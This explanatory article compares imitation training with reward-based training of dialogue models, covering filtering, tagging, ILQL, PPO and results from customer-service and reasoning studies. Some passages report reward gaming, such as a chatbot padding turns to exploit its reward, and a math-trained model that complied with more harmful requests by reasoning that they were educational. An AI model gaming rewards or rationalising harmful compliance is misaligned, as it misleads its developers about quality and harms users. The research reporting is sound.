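# Training dialogue models with rewards on good and bad replies, compared with imitating human replies

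## How dialogue models are trained and what counts as a good or bad reply

A dialogue model is a language model that answers messages. For example, when a customer writes that a blender arrived broken, the model writes the shop's reply. Developers can train it to imitate replies that people wrote, or they can have people or software judge replies and train the model to produce ones like those judged good. Most current systems use both methods. It is hard to tell what the judging adds, because the two methods usually differ in several other ways too.

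### Tokens, probabilities and parameters

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. To write a reply, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that ends the model's turn.

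The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y$ for a reply made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, define the reply's probability as a product with one factor for each token, which written out is

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

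A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the conversation and the part of the reply already written. Suppose the model gives "Refund" a probability of 0.2 as the opening token, "issued" 0.5 after that, the full stop 0.9 and the end of the turn 0.8. The reply "Refund issued." then has a probability of 0.072. Long replies have very small probabilities (twenty tokens at 0.5 each give about one in a million), so a low probability doesn't mean a reply is bad. In training, the change in probability is what matters. If "issued" rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the whole reply rises to about 0.086, and the combined probability of the other tokens that could have followed "Refund" falls by 0.1.

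The $\theta$ in the formula stands for the model's parameters, the numbers the network uses to turn text into these probabilities. Training adjusts these numbers, and a model's size is how many it has. Gemma 4 models have from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. The six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have from 0.9 billion to 375 billion, though the largest uses only about 23 billion for any one token. Much of the research on dialogue used far smaller models. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used models with 82 million and 355 million parameters.

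Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion tokens of such text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of news items and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and it includes both imitation and learning from judged replies.

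### Terms for judged replies

A human agent once answered the customer with the broken blender, "Sorry about that. I've started your refund, and it should arrive within five days." In *supervised imitation* (also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, and "teacher forcing" in older papers), developers train the model on this recorded answer, raising the probability of each of its tokens given the complaint and the tokens before it. Nobody has to mark the answer as good, because including it in the data already makes it a reply to imitate.

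Suppose a supervisor labels replies as good or bad. She marks the refund answer as good, so it becomes a *positive sample*. She marks another reply to the same complaint, "Please consult our returns policy", as bad. That reply becomes a *negative sample* only if the developers keep it in training as something to avoid, rather than deleting it. The labels can also be relative, so that a reply is positive if it is better than the average reply to that complaint and negative if it is worse.

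A *reward* is a number assigned to a reply for training, such as 0.9 for the refund answer and 0.3 for the brush-off. It may come from a hand-written rule, from a *reward model* (a model trained on human judgments to predict the reward of a new reply), or from a *judge* (a language model instructed to grade replies). A *preference pair* records which of two replies the supervisor prefers, without scoring either. If the supervisor compares the two replies to the blender complaint and picks the refund answer, that becomes the chosen reply and the brush-off becomes the rejected one. The pair doesn't show whether the chosen reply was good in itself, since both replies may be poor.

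Training on rewards can pull a model a long way from normal language, so developers often keep a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before that training began. In the shop's case this is the model that has imitated the agents' logs and still words its replies much as they did. A *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another) charges the model for moving away from the copy. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective behind most post-training as

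$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ of the model's own replies, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily drifting from it is penalized. The penalty for a single reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the shop's scoring rule scores apologies too highly, and training raises the probability of "Sorry, so sorry, so very sorry!" from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reply's reward. The faulty rule would have to give the reply a large bonus to outweigh that penalty.

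*On-policy* data are replies that the current model has just written ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that chooses what to do). For example, the shop's model drafts four answers to the blender complaint, a judge scores them, and training updates the model's parameters before it writes the next drafts. *Off-policy* data come from any other source, such as last year's human agents, another company's model, or the same model as it was a month ago. Zhao and colleagues base this distinction on who produced the text. They separate it from the distinction between online and offline learning, which depends on whether new data keep arriving during training or the set is fixed from the start.

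### A short history

In 2016, the usual chatbot was trained by imitation and answered "I don't know" to almost anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) started from such a model, trained on about 80 million message-and-reply pairs from subtitles, and had two copies talk to each other. A hand-written formula rewarded turns that were easy to answer, added something new and were coherent. The comparison model went beyond plain imitation by choosing among candidate replies according to how well reply and message predicted each other. Judges preferred the reward-trained model's five-turn conversations by 72% to 12%, but its single replies by only 40% to 36%. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used 14,232 recorded exchanges between people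 and more than 40 chatbots, and computed most of the rewards from users' reactions, such as cheerful wording or laughter. Without a KL penalty, the model learned to ask a question every turn and pad each turn to the 30-token limit. With the penalty, its language stayed plausible. A follow-up on 45,179 exchanges, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), compared models on the sum of five human ratings. The imitation-trained baseline scored 16.0, while reward-trained models with a KL penalty scored between 11.3 and 15.5, depending on the method and the reward, and the basic one without a penalty scored 8.7. The reward-trained models repeated themselves more, which the researchers attributed to the limited amount of data.

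The assistant recipes of 2022, above all OpenAI's InstructGPT, settled on three steps that the *RLHF Book* still treats as canonical: imitate well-written answers, train a reward model on human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. Imitation comes first because reward training needs a model that already produces replies worth scoring. The usual order in 2026 still begins there, with more stages after it. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) went from SFT to on-policy distillation, in which the model writes replies and a larger teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token, and then to reinforcement learning on several rewards, human feedback among them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) has SFT, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then the training of twelve specialist models, and finally distillation of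 the twelve into one. But the order is a habit and not a rule. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* the developers ran reinforcement learning first, on five separate specialists, merged the results and put SFT last to close the gaps that remained. (The model had by then met plenty of instruction-following examples late in its earlier training, so it did not come to the rewards raw.)

### Author, verdict and use

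The terms "imitation" and "reward" each combine answers to three separate questions: who wrote the reply, what kind of judgment it received, and whether bad replies stay in training. Jiang and colleagues, summarizing common usage, describe supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training on pairs annotated by experts and reinforcement learning as updating a model from its own generations. That is a fair description of typical practice, but either method can easily use replies from other sources.

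| Case | Author of the replies | Verdict | Poor replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of service logs | Human agents | None on single replies | Copied along with the rest |
| Filtering by Sodhi and colleagues | The imitation-trained model | Score for similarity to the human reply, cut to pass or fail | Out of the data |
| Teacher examples for *Muse Glimmer 30B* | A larger model | Score against a threshold | Out of the data |
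| Recorded chats of Jaques and colleagues | More than 40 chatbots | Score, mostly from the user's reaction | In the data, with low rewards |
| Anti-repetition stage for small models in *K2-Horizon* | The model itself | Comparison | In the data, as rejected replies |

A score can be converted into a good-or-bad mark by applying a threshold, and the scores of two replies to the same prompt can be converted into a preference pair. These conversions can't be reversed. A preference pair alone isn't enough to recover the scores or tell whether the chosen reply would have passed the threshold.

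The filtering rows most often cause confusion because these methods use a reward to select the training data, but then train only on positive samples. Sodhi and colleagues had an imitation-trained model write replies and automatically scored each one by how close its meaning was to the human agent's reply. They then trained the model further on only the high-scoring replies, with the same next-token objective as ordinary imitation. Meta's team did something similar on a larger scale. They kept only the teacher model outputs whose reward passed a threshold, and removed the rewards from the text before training on it.

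Sodhi and colleagues note that training only on good replies raises the probability of good tokens without necessarily lowering that of bad ones. For example, if training on the reply "Refund issued." raises the probability of "issued" by 0.1, the probabilities of other tokens must fall by a total of 0.1. That loss may fall entirely on "sent", which would have been just as good, and leave "denied" unchanged. Training on "Refund denied." as a negative sample lowers the probability of "denied" directly.

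A reward-guided model may beat an imitation-trained one for any of several reasons. Suppose the shop compares a model trained on its agents' logs with the same model after further training on filtered replies. The second model has had more training, on replies that a model wrote and a scoring rule selected using its own definition of a good reply. Sodhi and colleagues included a control model, trained further on all the machine-written replies, both good and bad. Comparing it with the filtered model comes much closer to isolating the effect of selection, because both learned from machine-written replies, although the amount of data still differs. This comparison can't show the effect of negative samples, because neither model was trained to make bad replies less likely.

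The same difficulty affects broader claims. Lambert argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalizes far better across domains than imitation because it works on whole replies rather than single tokens, teaches what makes a reply better rather than which reply to copy, and includes examples of what to avoid. These reasons may all be correct, but reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains on the model's own replies, while imitation uses someone else's. Comparing the two methods directly therefore cannot show which difference caused the result. To measure what the bad replies contribute, an experimenter would have to hold constant who or what wrote the replies, their scores and the amount of training, and change only whether the low-scoring replies are included.

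## What a model learns by imitating human replies

Jiang and colleagues write the goal of supervised imitation as minimizing the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all recorded pairs of a conversation $x$ and a reply $y$. Since a reply's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

$$L(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

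The cross-entropy loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token in the recorded reply. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one given 0.5 adds 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The user's words are left out of the sum. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of chat models, Meta set the loss on those words to zero, so the model learned to write replies rather than user messages.

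### One update, step by step

The last layer of the network gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score $z_v$, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. For a single position in the reply, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial z_v} = p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t],$$

where the last term is 1 for the recorded token and 0 for all others. Training moves each score against its slope. The recorded token's score rises in proportion to the probability it still lacks, and every other score falls in proportion to the probability that token already has.

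Suppose the shop's model has written "Refund", the agent's recorded reply continues with "issued", and only three tokens are possible.

| Next token | Probability before | Slope | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| issued (recorded) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.68 |
| sent | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.18 |
| denied | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |

The last column comes from subtracting the full slope from each score and applying the softmax again. The loss on this token falls from 0.69 to 0.38. The probability of the harmless "sent" falls by about 0.12, while that of "denied" falls by only 0.06, simply because "sent" started with a higher probability.

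Real updates are much smaller and average over many replies (64 at a time for Llama 2). They change the network's parameters rather than changing the scores directly. Since the model uses the same parameters for every conversation, raising the score for "issued" here also changes what the model writes to other customers.

### Why a perfect imitator is rude one time in ten

Suppose one in ten of the shop's many logged replies to the blender complaint is rude. For simplicity, treat "polite" and "rude" as the only options, and write $p$ for the model's probability of "rude". Each polite example pushes the score for "rude" down by $p$, and each rude example pushes it up by $1-p$. Over nine polite replies and one rude reply, the pushes cancel when $9p = 1 - p$, which gives $p = 0.1$. The same holds for any number of options. If a share $q_v$ of the recorded replies continues with token $v$, the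 average slope is $p_v - q_v$, which is zero only when the model's probability for $v$ matches its frequency in the data.

At $p = 0.1$ the average loss is about 0.33, the lowest value possible with these logs. A model that is rude one time in 1,000 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a model that is rude half the time, because it assigns a very low probability to the few rude replies in the logs.

Real models only approximate the minimum. Few complaints recur word for word, so a model pools what it has learned from similar ones. If agents are mostly rude to rude customers, it learns that pattern too. If the shop's software always picked the most probable reply instead of drawing one at random, a fault found in one reply out of ten would be hidden, but a fault found in six out of ten would appear every time.

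### What the loss cannot tell apart

A complaint usually has many good answers, but the log records only one of them. Jiang and colleagues show that imitation has the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a reward of one divided by the reply's current probability for an exact copy of the recorded reply, and zero for any other reply. If the recorded reply is "Refund issued." and the model gives it a probability of 0.072, the reward for producing it is about 14, while the reward for "Your refund is on its way" is zero. More data largely fixes this problem, because when many agents answer similar complaints, the log includes their various wordings in proportion to how often they use them. The harm also seems modest in practice. In the human ratings that Sodhi and colleagues collected for 100 customer-service exchanges, the imitation-trained model scored 1.98 out of 3 for similarity to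 the agent's actual reply but 2.62 for relevance to the conversation.

A more serious problem is that the loss penalizes every departure from the recorded wording, whether or not it matters to the customer. In one of Sodhi and colleagues' examples, the imitation-trained model asked for an account ID right after the customer had said they didn't have one. The loss has no term for such contradictions, and it can penalize a harmless synonym just as heavily. This makes it a poor guide to quality. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity, which is computed from the average loss per token, did not track the quality of their model's answers, so they chose which saved version of the model to keep by reading answers to 50 prompts. They also wrote their training answers in one uniform style, which improved results in early trials. Uniform data leave the model fewer arbitrary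 differences to learn, but no choice of data can make the loss count a wrong refund date as a worse error than a synonym.

The model also never trains on its own mistakes. During training, each token follows words that a person wrote, but in use it follows words the model wrote. If the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, about 63% of 100-token replies will contain at least one, and after a mistake the model is continuing text unlike the text it learned from. If it mistakenly writes "Your refund was denied", it will most likely go on to give a reason for the denial. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a distribution shift that can make errors compound.

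Better data help here up to a point. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on single questions and answers, then tested it in ten live conversations. In six of them, it stopped following the user's requests within three exchanges. After they added 30 example dialogues and trained again, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. The added dialogues gave the model examples of long conversations but didn't show it how to recover from an error.

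In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate long mathematical solutions that included the writer's false starts and corrections. In one geometry problem, the trained model made an arithmetic error, got a different result with a second method, then went back and fixed the error. Imitation can therefore teach a model to recover from errors if the corrections stay in the training data. A shop's logs would contain few corrections, since agents send finished messages, and any errors in them would still be the writers' rather than the model's.

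The last limit is the quality of the writers, as the one-in-ten example suggests. Better data can fix this directly, and developers have relied on that. Meta's team left out millions of examples from outside sources and got better results with a smaller number of commissioned ones, stopping at 27,540. Even paid writers varied in quality, and the choice of vendor markedly affected the resulting models. The team then compared 180 of the human answers with answers from the model trained on them, and found that the model's were often competitive. After that, the team had annotators spend more of their time choosing between two replies, and collected over a million such comparisons.

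According to *Llama 2*, many on the team at first preferred written answers because they gave a denser signal than comparisons. Every token of a written answer is a target, while a comparison yields one judgment about two whole replies. But once a model writes about as well as its annotators, it learns little from more of their answers. They may still recognize the better of two replies, even if they couldn't have written it.

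### What small curated sets achieved

Imitation has no reward, so the model has no scoring errors to exploit. In the 2020 comparison by Jaques and colleagues, imitation received higher human ratings than every reward-trained model. Training is also steady because the targets stay fixed. When Ren and colleagues repeated their main experiment with three random seeds, final scores on a set of competition math problems averaged 95.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

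The best-known case for imitation alone is LIMA, which Zhou and colleagues made by training a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, without rewards. They drew 750 examples from question-and-answer sites, how-to articles and a forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and took the other 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading systems of April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had learned from human feedback, in 65%.

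Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The comparison between LIMA and DaVinci003 is weak support for it, because the two started from different base models. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is a cleaner test, because Zhou and colleagues trained that model from the same base as LIMA, using 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA usually won, even though it was trained on about one-fiftieth as much data.

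Further trials on a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters and ChatGPT as the grader, supported the same conclusion. Filtering 2,000 answers from the site Stack Exchange for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, but enlarging the filtered set up to sixteenfold did not improve it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that such careful selection of examples is hard to scale up.

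Later work questioned what the crowd workers and graders had been responding to. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that, on school mathematics problems judged by GPT-4o, a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples won more comparisons than a model trained on 1,000 worked mathematics solutions, even though many of its answers were wrong. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets, without curating them. Two AI judges preferred models trained on these to models trained on LIMA's selection. A few good examples can give a base model the manner of an assistant, but preference comparisons are much weaker evidence of whether its answers are correct.

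### Whether imitation only memorizes

If imitation mostly teaches a style of reply, it may fail when the task changes. The clearest evidence for this comes from reasoning tasks, not dialogue. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) started with an 11-billion-parameter model that had already had some imitation training. They trained one copy with more imitation and another with reinforcement learning, using equal computation, and then changed the task. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". Other tests changed only the images.

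| What changed in the test | Before | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Compass directions to left and right (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Black suits to red suits (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New York to other cities (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Imitation made the model worse than its starting point in every row. In the navigation task, every recorded answer had used compass words, and the model had evidently learned to use them regardless of the instructions. The phrase "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" spread widely after this paper, but its experiments also show that the two methods depend on each other. Reinforcement learning without any earlier imitation failed in every run because the scoring software could not score the base model's rambling answers. It also failed to restore the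 performance of a model that had imitated for too long. Much of its advantage in the card game came from letting the model see a checker's verdict and try again. Under the new rule, reinforcement learning added 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but only 0.48 with one.

Ren and colleagues argue that several reported failures of imitation came from stopping training too early. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by a larger model, and used solutions whose answers software had checked as correct. Each solution included a long chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. After one pass through the data, the length used in some earlier research, the model showed large gains in mathematics and mixed results elsewhere. They continued for eight passes and tested the model along the way.

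| Test | Base model | Step 20 | One pass (step 80) | Eight passes (step 640) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

Scores on subjects absent from the training data fell steeply and then rose above their starting level. Answer length moved in the opposite direction, rising on the science questions from about 1,000 tokens to 23,000 at step 20 and then falling to 9,000. This suggests that the model first copied the look of long reasoning and only later learned to use it. Ren and colleagues saw clear overfitting only when they doubled both the learning rate and the number of passes over the data and never lowered the rate during training.

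The recovery depended on the model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters, given the same data and schedule, ended slightly below its starting point in mathematics (56.2% against 58.9%) and kept writing science answers of about 28,000 tokens. The 14-billion-parameter model complied with 20.0% of a set of harmful requests before training and 53.7% after it, although the training data contained only mathematics. When Ren and colleagues trained it on only the final worked solutions, without the chains of thought, it complied with 23.3%. After training on the full chains, the model often wrote reasoning that justified answering, for example that the request was educational.

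Researchers still disagree about whether imitation then matches reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues ran both on the same base model and problems for the same number of updates, and imitation scored higher on all five reasoning tests, with 63.3% against 51.2% in science. But the imitating model copied a larger model's solutions, while the reward-trained model had to find its own, and the total computation differed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, also used the same base models and data for both methods, but found the reverse. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 77.6% of commonsense questions correctly at the start, 30.1% after imitation and 76.1% after reinforcement learning, although both methods raised its mathematics score by about 30 points. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Ren and colleagues also saw weaker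 recovery in their smaller models.

Ren and colleagues got good results from imitating another model but bad ones in their one trial with human-written solutions. In that trial, they kept the same problems but replaced the larger model's solutions with human ones, which were short and often skipped steps. The 14-billion-parameter model's programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and its instruction-following score from 64.2% to 52.8%, and longer training recovered little or none of the loss. Training it instead on the larger model's solutions without their chains of thought raised the two scores to 40.3% and 71.7%, though these solutions were also fairly short. On open-ended requests, the test closest to dialogue, a reward model gave the base model an average score of 0.53. Imitating the larger model's short solutions raised that to 2.11, and imitating the human ones lowered it to −0.45.

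## Filtering or tagging replies by score before imitating them

A model trained by imitation copies good and bad replies alike, so the simplest way to use a score is to change what the model copies. The shop could delete the rude replies from its logs before training, or keep them and label them as rude. Either way, the model still learns by imitation. Comparing the two resulting models gives a first indication of whether bad replies are worth keeping.

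### What each method does with a bad reply

*Filtering* imitates only the replies whose reward $r(x,y)$ reaches a threshold $c$:

$$L_{\text{filter}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\; r(x,y)\,\ge\, c}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

One method is to train the model to imitate only the top-scoring replies. Sodhi and colleagues call this TF Top, for teacher forcing on the top replies. It leaves bad replies out of training, so they have no influence on the model.

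*Tagging* keeps every reply and puts a label in front of it that stands for its score. Sodhi and colleagues call this a decision transformer, after a method from general reinforcement learning. If $k(r)$ is the label for a reward $r$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{tag}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, k(r))].$$

In use, the software always supplies the top label, and the model writes the kind of reply that followed that label in training. Training on a bad reply makes its wording more likely only after the label for bad replies.

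Suppose ten agents began their answers to the blender complaint with "Refund" and continued with "issued" five times, "sent" three times and "denied" twice. The supervisor marks the two denials as bad. Filtering leaves eight replies, and a model that matches their frequencies gives "issued" a probability of 0.625, "sent" 0.375 and "denied" zero. A tagged model trains on all ten replies, but only those eight carry the "good" label, so its probabilities after that label are the same.

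This holds for any pass-or-fail score. If $\mu(y \mid x)$ is the frequency of a reply in the full data, both methods have their lowest loss at

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) \ge c]}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y') \ge c]},$$

which is the frequency of the reply among those that passed. With unlimited data, and a model flexible enough to match any frequencies, the bad replies would add nothing. Filtering would also remove bad tokens in the end, because the examples keep pushing "issued" and "sent" back up and none ever does that for "denied". The decline gets slower and slower, however, as the probability of "denied" shrinks.

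Because real data are limited, filtering and tagging can give different results. If only one reply in ten passes the filter, a tagged model trains on ten times as many replies as a filtered one. Most of them are bad, but they still mention the shop's products and procedures, and the contrast between labels can teach the model what separates good replies from bad. But tagging is a harder task, because the model has to learn a different set of replies for each label. Sodhi and colleagues expect tagging to do better only when the replies that filtering discards contain something the imitation-trained model hasn't already learned. Both methods need some good replies in the data.

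A third method trains a *critic*, a model that predicts how much reward a reply will earn while it is still being written. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, introduced a version known as ILQL. Its critic makes two predictions: $V(h)$, the reward to expect after the text so far, $h$, and $Q(h,a)$, the reward to expect if the next token is $a$. Training moves $Q$ toward any reward received at that step plus the value $V$ of the next position. It moves $V$ toward the upper part of the range of $Q$ for the tokens in the data, so that $V$ estimates what a good continuation would earn, not an average one. The critic then adjusts the token probabilities of an ordinary imitation-trained model $\pi_0$:

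$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto \pi_0(a \mid h)\; e^{\eta\,(Q(h,a) - V(h))},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Take the shop's model with "issued" at 0.5, "sent" at 0.3 and "denied" at 0.2, and suppose the critic values the first two at 0.8 and "denied" at 0.4. With $\eta$ at 4, "denied" falls to about 0.05, while "issued" rises to 0.60 and "sent" to 0.36. Bad replies matter directly here, because they are how the critic learns that "denied" has a low value. A critic can also rank finished replies, so that the imitation-trained model writes several candidates and the software sends the one with the highest value.

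### The comparison on customer-service dialogue

Sodhi and colleagues tested these methods on three collections of task-oriented conversations. ABCD has over 10,000 conversations between customers and a retailer's agents, MultiWOZ 2.2 has over 10,000 about hotel, train, restaurant and similar bookings, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 about cinema tickets. They first trained a model by imitation on all the conversations. For each partial conversation, they then collected six replies, one from the human agent and five from the model. They compared each reply with the human one using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and gave it a reward of 1 if it scored at least 0.6 and 0 otherwise. They then trained the imitation model further on 20% or 80% of this collection.

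The table gives the percentage of replies that earned the reward for each version of the 82-million-parameter model. The first row is the starting model, which did not use the new collection, so its figures are the same for both collection sizes.

| Training | ABCD, 20% | ABCD, 80% | MultiWOZ, 20% | MultiWOZ, 80% | TaskMaster, 20% | TaskMaster, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.6 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
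| Then all replies, no selection | 26.9 | 28.5 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| Then filtering | 28.1 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 17.9 | 43.1 | 45.3 |
| Then tagging | 29.9 | 32.1 | 17.0 | 17.1 | 43.6 | 46.0 |

With 80% of the data, filtering improved on the starting model by 3.1 points on ABCD, 4.9 on MultiWOZ and 0.7 on TaskMaster. Further training on all six replies, good and bad, gained 0.9, 3.3 and 0.4 points, so about 29% to 67% of filtering's apparent gain, depending on the dataset, did not depend on selecting replies. One of the six replies was human, so this further training repeated some of the original imitation. It also left the customer's words out of the loss, which may have helped by itself.

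Selecting replies by score still gave a further gain, which depended on the threshold. When Sodhi and colleagues raised the threshold step by step on ABCD, the filtered model's similarity to the human replies rose and then fell. At the strictest setting, only the human replies remained, and the model did about as well as the one trained by imitation alone. The best results came from adding the model's own close paraphrases to the human replies, which gave it several acceptable wordings for the same situation.

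Comparing tagging with filtering is the most direct test of whether bad replies help, because tagging keeps them and filtering drops them. With 20% of the data, tagging led by 1.8 points on ABCD, 2.0 on MultiWOZ and 0.5 on TaskMaster. With 80%, it led by 1.4 points on ABCD and 0.7 on TaskMaster but trailed by 0.8 on MultiWOZ. Sodhi and colleagues conclude that keeping the bad replies helps mainly when data are scarce, as one would expect from the argument about unlimited data. The average lead shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4, but nearly all of the change comes from MultiWOZ. With 20% of the data, no method beat the starting model on TaskMaster. The tagged model's scores also differ by 0.5 to 0.7 points between two of the paper's tables, so gaps of that size are weak evidence that one method is better.

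Five annotators then rated replies from the 80% models, judging 20 ABCD examples each on scales from 1 to 3. Average similarity to the agent's reply was 1.98 for imitation, 2.27 for filtering and 2.36 for tagging. Average relevance to the conversation was 2.62, 2.78 and 2.85, respectively. Filtering and tagging both improved on imitation by statistically significant margins, although filtering's gain in relevance was only narrowly significant (p = 0.043). Sodhi and colleagues did not report a test between tagging and filtering, and differences of less than 0.1 on 100 examples are weak evidence that tagging is better.

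### A reward made from human replies

The reward in these experiments is similarity to what a person wrote. All the models are therefore still learning to imitate the agents, and the reward only allows for differences in wording. The experiments cannot show that rewards produce better replies than the agents gave, because a better reply with a different meaning would have scored zero. The human ratings are consistent with this, since tagging raised similarity more (0.38 points) than relevance (0.23).

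Filtering or tagging by a similarity score can also leave factual errors in a model's replies. In one MultiWOZ conversation, a customer asked for the departure time and price of a train, and the human agent answered 9:24 and £80.80. The imitation-trained model instead announced a booking and gave a reference number. The filtered and tagged models had learned to reply with a time and price, but they invented both. The filtered model gave 22:00 and £37.80, and the tagged model gave 22:40 and £23.60.

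Sodhi and colleagues ran one check that the reward did not cover. They replaced the system's side of MultiWOZ conversations with generated replies and had another model work out the user's booking details. This second model got all the details right in 56.5% of cases with the human replies, 47.4% with the filtered model's and 45.8% with the imitation model's. Filtering closed only a small part of the gap between imitation and the human replies, partly because no model could have guessed facts such as the name of a restaurant the agent had looked up.

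The study also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), which scores the model's new replies during training. PPO earned the reward on 27.4% of ABCD replies, 14.7% on MultiWOZ and 45.2% on TaskMaster, compared with 31.4%, 17.6% and 46.5% for tagging. According to the paper's text, PPO beat imitation, but on ABCD imitation scored slightly higher, at 27.6%. PPO's ABCD score fluctuated during training, at 27.2%, 26.8% and 27.4% after one, three and five passes. A stronger KL penalty raised it to 27.9%. PPO took 1.95 hours per pass, compared with 1.24 for tagging and 0.48 for filtering, because it had to generate and score new replies during training.

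The two methods differ in more than whether their data was fixed or fresh. The tagged model trained on human replies under the top label, while those replies affected PPO only through the score. Only about one sampled reply in four earned any reward on ABCD, so PPO had little to learn from. PPO can do much better with other rewards and larger models.

### When most of the data are bad

The customer-service logs came from competent agents, so they contained little for a model to avoid. Snell and colleagues varied the proportion of bad data by changing the reward while keeping the dialogues the same. Their model asked questions about a hidden picture and lost one point for each round in which a separate model couldn't identify the picture from the conversation. The recorded human dialogues already scored well under this reward, and the methods performed almost equally: −5.25 for imitation,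 −5.07 for filtering and −5.21 for ILQL.

They then took off two points each time the other speaker answered "yes" or "no". Because people ask many yes-or-no questions, much of the same data now consisted of bad examples. Imitation scored −10.85, filtering −7.48, tagging −6.70 and ILQL −5.57. The methods that made more use of the bad examples did better, and the gaps were well above the measurement errors of at most 0.27 points.

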